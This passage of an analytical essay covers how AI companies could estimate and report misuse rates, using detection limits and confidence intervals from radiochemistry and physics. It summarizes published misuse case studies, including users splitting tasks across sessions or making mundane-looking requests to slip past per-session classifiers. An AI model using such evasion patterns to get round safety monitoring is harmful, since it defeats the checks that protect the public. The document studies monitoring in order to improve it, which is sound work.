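For misuse in the ordinary sense, the companies mostly publish case studies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including Russian espionage, missile development in Yemen and a network of fake dating apps. It presents these as the most notable and novel activity found so far, not as typical misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts over 40 networks since February 2024, and the 2026 report of the same title again presents case studies.

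These reports are good evidence that such misuse happens, because investigators looked at each operation in detail and a single confirmed case is enough. But nobody can turn the number of cases into a share of traffic without knowing how much traffic the investigators searched and how many cases they missed.

The closest thing to a count in Anthropic's report comes from a search of 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that Anthropic considers adversarial. The search found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Only some could also have served a weapons program, so even this figure is a count of efforts worth examining rather than of misuse.

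The cases also show how much a rate would depend on the unit being counted. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian group that was building software for armed drones, but eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work. In another case, one account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer used Claude to draft a grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. A count of accounts would exaggerate the drone group's misuse and hide most of the reseller's customers.

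A classifier that reads one session at a time might miss misuse that is spread across sessions. Missile developers in Yemen split their work between sessions so that none revealed its full purpose. A Russian buyer of military goods asked for quotes and supplier lists, and each request looked mundane by itself. The classifier's sensitivity per session could be close to zero for such users, even if an investigator who saw the whole account would have no doubt about their purpose.

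In two of the biology cases, researchers used Claude to study and redesign toxins, work that could lead to medicines or weapons, and Anthropic's classifier let most of it through by design. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intent in such highly technical areas. If so, s − f is close to zero for these requests, and the flag rate is almost no help in estimating how many are harmful.

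OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, and that they check for scams millions of times a month, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. Taken literally, this means that people use it to run scams at least a third as often as to check for them, which could be a million times a month or more.

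The ratio is sensitive to the classifier mistaking questions about scams for attempts to run them. This can happen when someone pastes in a suspicious message to ask whether it is genuine, because the request then contains the text of a scam. If the classifier made this mistake on 5% of those questions, and real questions were three times as common as real attempts, the count of attempts would be about 15% too high, which would be tolerable. False flags from the rest of ChatGPT's traffic could matter much more, because there is so much of it.

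### Finding misuse with Clio

In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe Anthropic's tool for finding patterns across large numbers of conversations. A model summarizes each conversation, a program groups similar summaries, and another model gives each group a title. At the prices they give, running it costs about $49 for 100,000 conversations, so computing costs are unlikely to be what prevents companies from publishing rates.

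Tamkin and colleagues report shares of traffic for common uses. Web and mobile app development, for example, made up over 10% of conversations. For abuse, they describe cases instead, such as a network of automated accounts that used Claude to produce spam for search engines. None of the conversations in that network broke the rules on their own, and only the pattern across accounts revealed the abuse.

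Clio's best-known accuracy figure, 94%, measures how well it recovered the topics of 19,476 synthetic conversations, so it doesn't directly show how well Clio detects rare misuse. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio isn't useful for finding rare patterns, such as a single example of extreme misuse, because it works by grouping many similar conversations.

Clio was also used to check Anthropic's safety classifiers. A model scored how concerning each conversation was, and the average score for each group correlated at 0.71 with the share of the group that the classifiers had flagged. This shows that the classifiers tend to flag the right groups, but it is almost no help in estimating the background rate of false flags, since falsely flagging an extra 1% of the conversations in every group would leave the correlation unchanged.

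The reported errors are more informative. The classifiers wrongly flagged job applications, ordinary programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They flagged 60% of conversations in a group about extreme sexual and violent fiction, but only 31% in a group about unrestricted role-play. If every conversation in both groups broke the rules, sensitivity would be about twice as high for the first group as for the second, and overall sensitivity would depend on the mix of conversations, as it does with disguised requests.

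### Banned accounts

The largest published numbers are counts of enforcement. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, and the 2025 report lists 690,000 for the first half of 2025. A reader might conclude that misuse had grown more than sixteenfold.

The ban figures cannot show whether harmful use has become more common. The 2025 page describes bans for breaking the usage policy, which covers harmful uses. The 2026 page also mentions the terms of service and the rules on which countries Anthropic serves. Neither page gives the total number of accounts or breaks down the bans by type of harm. Anthropic may also have become better at finding violations, and people it bans can open new accounts, which it then bans too.

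Appeals provide a little information about mistaken bans. In the first half of 2026, users appealed 398,000 times and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of all bans. The true share of mistaken bans could be well above 0.4%, because many people never appeal, and well below 11%, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Anthropic could narrow this range by reviewing a random sample of bans.

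One of the enforcement counts probably has very few false positives. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports of suspected child sexual abuse material or exploitation to the US clearinghouse for such reports, and 12,614 of them came from *hash matching*, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with a database of fingerprints from known illegal files. Hash matching almost never flags the wrong file, but it misses material that is not in the database, so its count is a credible minimum. Anthropic lists the 2,018 reports from a machine-learning classifier separately, so readers can treat them with more caution.

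### How often safeguards intervene

Companies sometimes publish how often their blocking systems act. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the copying of the model's abilities trigger in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. When they do, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic set the safeguards cautiously and expects them to catch harmless requests too. At launch they covered most questions about biology.

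Two months later, a new version of the biology classifier reduced these interventions by about 85% in testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic had rewritten the rules to allow more medical and educational questions, then retrained the classifier. If the new version still catches the harmful requests the old one caught, at least 85% of the old interventions involved requests Anthropic is now willing to let the model answer.

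The rates also differ from model to model. In the system card for the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that the model's cybersecurity safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. If many users moved from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1, the overall rate of interventions would rise even if their requests stayed the same.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an estimate from the original Fable 5 system card that safeguards against help with developing frontier AI models would affect about 0.03% of traffic. This rate is unusually low, and low enough for the limits in the earlier table to matter. But it is an estimate of how often the safeguards would act, not how often misuse occurs, and developing an AI model is not in itself misuse.

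An OpenAI method comes closer to what a misuse rate would need. For the *GPT-5.5* system card, OpenAI took conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, removed identifying details, and had the new model write a new final reply to each. OpenAI then labeled the replies automatically to estimate how often the model produces disallowed content. This measures the model's failures, not users' intentions, but OpenAI could label users' requests in a similar way.

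The labels would still need a stated policy. When OpenAI investigated one of GPT-5.5's other test scores, it traced the result to requests to translate disallowed text, and its rules permit such requests. At Anthropic, Tamkin and colleagues list translations of sexually explicit material among the violations that the classifiers often missed. The same request could therefore count as a false positive at one company and a missed violation at the other.

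## Should a detection limit decide what is published?

A company that knows its classifier's error rates can calculate a detection limit in minutes, and it should publish that limit. It should not use the limit to decide which results to publish, because withholding results below it distorts averages and hides trends.

### Limits as a condition of a license

When Currie wrote his 1984 manual, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was setting numerical detection limits for radioactive substances and making them part of each nuclear power plant's operating license. The limits were well below the levels that would worry public health officials. A laboratory met the requirement if its own detection limit was no higher than the prescribed one. If it then found nothing, people knew that it could reliably have detected any amount above the prescribed limit.

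An AI company's statement that it found no misuse of some kind means little without a detection limit. Suppose a regulator required companies to detect a certain misuse at 10 requests per million. With a 5% bound on the background, the example classifier would fail, because its floor is 125 per million however large the log. Classifier B would pass on a log of one billion requests, with a detection limit of 4.4 per million. Someone buying a monitoring system could make the same comparison, but not from accuracy figures.

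A required detection limit also removes an advantage of weak monitoring. Plants had to report any radioactivity they detected in materials without a prescribed limit, such as oil and charcoal, so better instruments meant more to report. Similarly, a company with a good classifier will find misuse that a competitor with a bad one misses, and may look worse as a result.

Currie insisted that the limit cover the whole measurement, from sampling to the final report, because the limit for a single stage can be far lower. If people confirm the flags, for example, the company has to include their mistakes in the limit. He also advised recalculating the limit for each sample, so a company that planned to meet the requirement may miss it in a month when the background rises.

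Outsiders can test a claimed limit. Currie and the people he visited discussed sending laboratories unmarked samples slightly above the required limit, perhaps by 50%. Laboratories could easily recognize the government's existing check samples and often gave them special attention. An auditor of an AI company could send test requests through ordinary accounts so that the company doesn't recognize them and treat them differently.

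The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires services that transmit or host users' content to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. This applies to a chatbot only if it counts as such a service, and the act's reporting rules do not require prevalence or a detection limit. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report individual serious incidents, not rates.

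### An AI audit that states its own power

Some AI researchers already calculate what their audits for benchmark *contamination* can detect. A benchmark is contaminated if the model saw its questions during training, which may inflate the model's score. An auditor who finds no sign of contamination may have a clean benchmark or a weak test. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, try to tell these apart by estimating the test's power before the audit.

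They run the test on questions that the model has seen and on similar ones that it has not. The difference between the two average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores for unseen questions, is the test's *efficacy*, e. With a 5% risk of a false detection, an audit of m questions has about an 80% chance of detecting a contaminated share of

2.486 / (e√m)

This is Currie's detection limit in another form, with a 20% risk of a miss instead of 5%. For a classifier that only flags or passes each request, e is (s − f)/√[f(1 − f)], which is about 25 for the example classifier. With one million requests, the limit is 98 per million. This agrees with the earlier finding that the company would detect 100 harmful requests about 80% of the time.

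Shihab and colleagues then tested the formula against actual audits. It gave too few questions for all nine combinations of model and text that passed their checks. The audits should have detected contamination 80% of the time, but their detection rates ranged from 1% to 74%. The likely cause is the normal approximation, which is inaccurate for so few questions, although the experiments did not isolate its effect. When the number of questions was instead chosen by simulating the real test, eight of the nine combinations had detection rates of 78.5% to 92%. For the ninth, the method produced no recommended number.

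They also derived a lower bound on the contaminated share that requires very few assumptions. The bound was valid, but it was useless at the size of their audits because it never rose above zero. They published this failure along with the rest, which makes their negative results interpretable.

An outside auditor of a closed model usually can't do any of this, because nobody outside the company knows which questions the model has seen. The auditor also can't calculate a misuse classifier's detection limit without its false positive rate, which only the company can measure.

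### How much the 5% risks matter

One objection to publishing a limit is that it depends on an arbitrary choice of error risks. According to *On Computing Upper Limits to Source Intensities* (Kashyap, van Dyk and colleagues, 2010), astronomers have traditionally accepted a 0.3% risk of a false detection and a 50% risk of a miss. If the background is known exactly, this convention gives the example log a limit of 109 harmful requests per million, Currie's gives 134, and a 1% risk of each error gives 191.

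A company could choose whichever convention makes its results look best, so Kashyap and colleagues recommend stating both risks beside every limit. But the choice of convention changes the limit by less than a factor of two. Allowing for a 5% error in the background raises the limit from 134 to 259, so a company that hides its background error misleads readers more than one that picks a convenient convention.

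### When one case is enough

For the gravest harms, such as help with a biological weapon, the rate hardly matters because one confirmed case calls for action. With a detection limit of 259 per million, a log of a million requests could contain over 200 such requests that counting flags would not reliably detect. The company needs people to investigate individual flags, and a classifier strict enough to keep the number of flags manageable. Publishing the limit is still useful because it shows that counting flags is the wrong safeguard against these harms.

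Currie encountered a similar problem with cerium-144, a radioactive substance that is hard to measure among large amounts of radioactive cobalt. During one visit, someone suggested relaxing the required detection limit in such cases because the cerium contributed so little to the total. During another visit, someone urged caution because even a little cerium could indicate the presence of elements heavier than uranium. An AI company whose harmless traffic is hard to classify might likewise ask a regulator to relax its limit. The regulator should refuse if the misuse is dangerous no matter how rare it is.

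### Results below the limit

The objection with the most evidence is that people report low results in inconsistent and biased ways. When Currie visited laboratories, he found them recording undetected amounts as zero, the detection limit, half that limit, or some other upper value. One group kept its original figures so that it could average them properly, but reported the same data in two different biased ways because two users had different policies.

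Suppose the true rate of some misuse is 25 per million, and a company checks a million requests each week against a known background. The net count will exceed the critical level in about one week out of six. The company's long-run average depends on what it records in the other weeks:

| Record for a week without a detection | Long-run average |
|---|---|
| The actual estimate, even if negative | 25 per million |
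| Nothing | 86 per million |
| Zero | 14 per million |
| Half the detection limit | 70 per million |
| The detection limit | 126 per million |

Leaving out weeks below the detection limit also hides trends. If the true rate doubled to 50 per million, the average of the remaining weeks would rise only from 86 to 92.

Currie's manual describes an international comparison of measurements of radioactive zirconium and niobium in seawater. Only eight of the 15 results could be averaged, because the others were reported as "not detected" or only as an upper limit. The true value was essentially zero and the missing results included the negative estimates, so the average was bound to be too high. Statisticians can recover some, but not all, of the lost information if they know how many results are missing.

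His remedy was to record every estimate, even a negative one, with its standard deviation, the number of observations and a bound on systematic error. By the end of the 1990s, chemists had agreed internationally on how to define the limits, but Currie (1999), in *Detection and Quantification Capabilities and the Evaluation of Low-Level Data*, still cited biased reporting of non-detections as an example of the remaining problems.

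Selective reporting also makes confidence intervals less reliable. Kashyap and colleagues calculated that if astronomers publish intervals only for sources they detect, a nominal 95% interval can in extreme cases contain the true brightness well under 25% of the time. This is because very faint sources pass the detection threshold only when chance makes them look brighter than they are.

This is a good reason to publish results below the limit. It is no reason to keep the limit itself secret.

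### How to report an estimate near zero

If the million-request log produces 970 flags against a background of 1,000, the net count is −30 and the estimated prevalence is −38 per million. Readers need a range of possible values for the true prevalence alongside this estimate.

The usual methods don't always give a usable upper bound. A one-sided 95% bound on prevalence falls below zero if the classifier flags fewer than 948 requests, which happens in one out of twenty logs with no harmful requests. The company would then be reporting that no possible prevalence fits its data.

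The company makes a subtler error if it looks at the result before choosing what to report. Feldman and Cousins, in *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals*, imagine a physicist who gives a two-sided interval if the result is at least three standard deviations above zero, and only an upper bound otherwise. They call this *flip-flopping*. At the 90% level, either method would be wrong 10% of the time if the physicist always used it, but switching between them is wrong 15% of the time for a range of true values. In that range, 10% of the time the result is so low that the upper bound falls below the true value, and another 5% of the time it is so high that the whole interval lies above the true value. In the example log, with the background known exactly, this range runs from about 54 to 169 harmful requests per million, which includes the true value of 100.

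Feldman and Cousins solve both problems with one procedure. For each possible true value, they work out which results would be compatible with it. They rank the possible results by the ratio

R = (probability of the result under this value) / (probability of the result under the best-fitting value that is not negative)

and accept them in order, starting with the highest ratio, until the accepted results have a total probability of 95%. The interval for an actual result then consists of every true value that accepts it.

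This interval starts at zero for low results and has both ends above zero for higher ones, so the company never has to choose between reporting an upper bound and a two-sided interval. It is also never empty. In the normal approximation, the lower end of a 95% interval rises above zero when the net count passes 1.645 standard deviations, which is Currie's critical level, so the interval excludes zero exactly when the result counts as a detection. However, the upper bound is somewhat looser for results near zero. At a net count of exactly zero, it is 1.96 standard deviations, compared with 1.645 for the one-sided bound.

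### Whether an interval makes the limit unnecessary

A detection limit is useful even when a result comes with an interval, because it describes the method and the company can calculate it before seeing any flags. The interval depends on the count, which depends partly on luck. But the interval already shows how uncertain a result is, so a detection limit adds little when judging that result after the fact.

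For the log with 970 flags, if the background is known exactly, the 95% Feldman–Cousins interval runs from zero to about 45 per million. The company's detection limit is 134 per million, so it could not count on noticing misuse at the interval's upper end. That end is so low only because the classifier happened to make fewer mistakes than usual. Kashyap and colleagues found that a source as bright as the upper end of a standard interval could have a detection probability as low as 20% or close to 100%, so readers cannot work out the limit from the interval.

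To address this problem, Feldman and Cousins recommend that when a result is below the expected background, researchers also publish the experiment's "sensitivity", meaning the average upper bound over many repetitions with no signal. (This is unrelated to a classifier's sensitivity.) An experiment that records two events when 3.5 background events are expected has a 90% upper bound of 2.7 events, but its sensitivity is 4.6. For the example log, the average 95% upper bound is about 80 per million, so readers can see that 45 was a lucky result.

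Kashyap and colleagues recommend publishing both the limit and the interval. According to the IAEA's guide, the international standard for radioactivity measurements also includes both. Astronomers have often confused the two, partly because "upper limit" can mean either the detection limit or the top of an interval. A company should say which one it means.

A Bayesian analysis needs no cutoff either. It combines the data with a *prior*, which is how likely each prevalence seemed beforehand, to give an updated probability for each value. Feldman and Cousins think that scientists should probably make decisions this way, but they prefer confidence intervals for publication because people's priors differ. If a company publishes its number of flags, its expected background and the factor that converts flags into requests, with their uncertainties, readers can calculate confidence intervals or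 apply their own priors. A regulator who must approve a monitoring system before it has produced any data still needs to know the detection limit.

### A model report

Suppose the million-request log produces 1,080 flags, and the company knows its background to within 5%. The interval has to allow for that error as well as for chance. *Detection of VHE Gamma Radiation from the Pulsar Wind Nebula MSH 15-52* (2009), a study in gamma-ray astronomy, notes that the Feldman–Cousins method can include systematic errors. A simple and cautious way is to calculate the interval for backgrounds of 950 and 1,050 and report the lowest and highest ends. The company could then publish:

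| Item | Reported value |
|---|---|
| Requests in the log | 1,000,000 |
| Flags | 1,080 |
| Expected background | 1,000, known to within 5% |
| Sensitivity on test requests | 0.8 |
| Net count | 80 |
| Critical level | 102 net flags, so no detection |
| Estimated prevalence | 100 per million |
| Standard error from chance | 41 per million |
| Possible error from the background | 63 per million in either direction |
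| 95% interval, allowing for both | 0 to 243 per million |
| Detection limit, with a 5% risk of each wrong conclusion | 259 per million |
| Lowest rate measurable to within 10%, even with a larger log | 626 per million |

The report should also define the misuse, describe how the company measured the two error rates, and list any changes to the classifier or policy since the last report. It should name the customers and kinds of request excluded from the count.

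For readers who want a short summary, the company could write, "We did not reliably detect this misuse. The rate could be anywhere from zero to 243 requests per million, and our method reliably detects only rates of 259 per million or more."

If the next month's log contained 970 flags, the company would report an estimate of −38 per million and an interval from zero to about 102. The critical level and detection limit would stay the same. The average of the two months' estimates would be 31 per million, with less random error than either estimate alone. The possible error from the background would still be 63 per million, because both months rely on the same measurement of the false positive rate.
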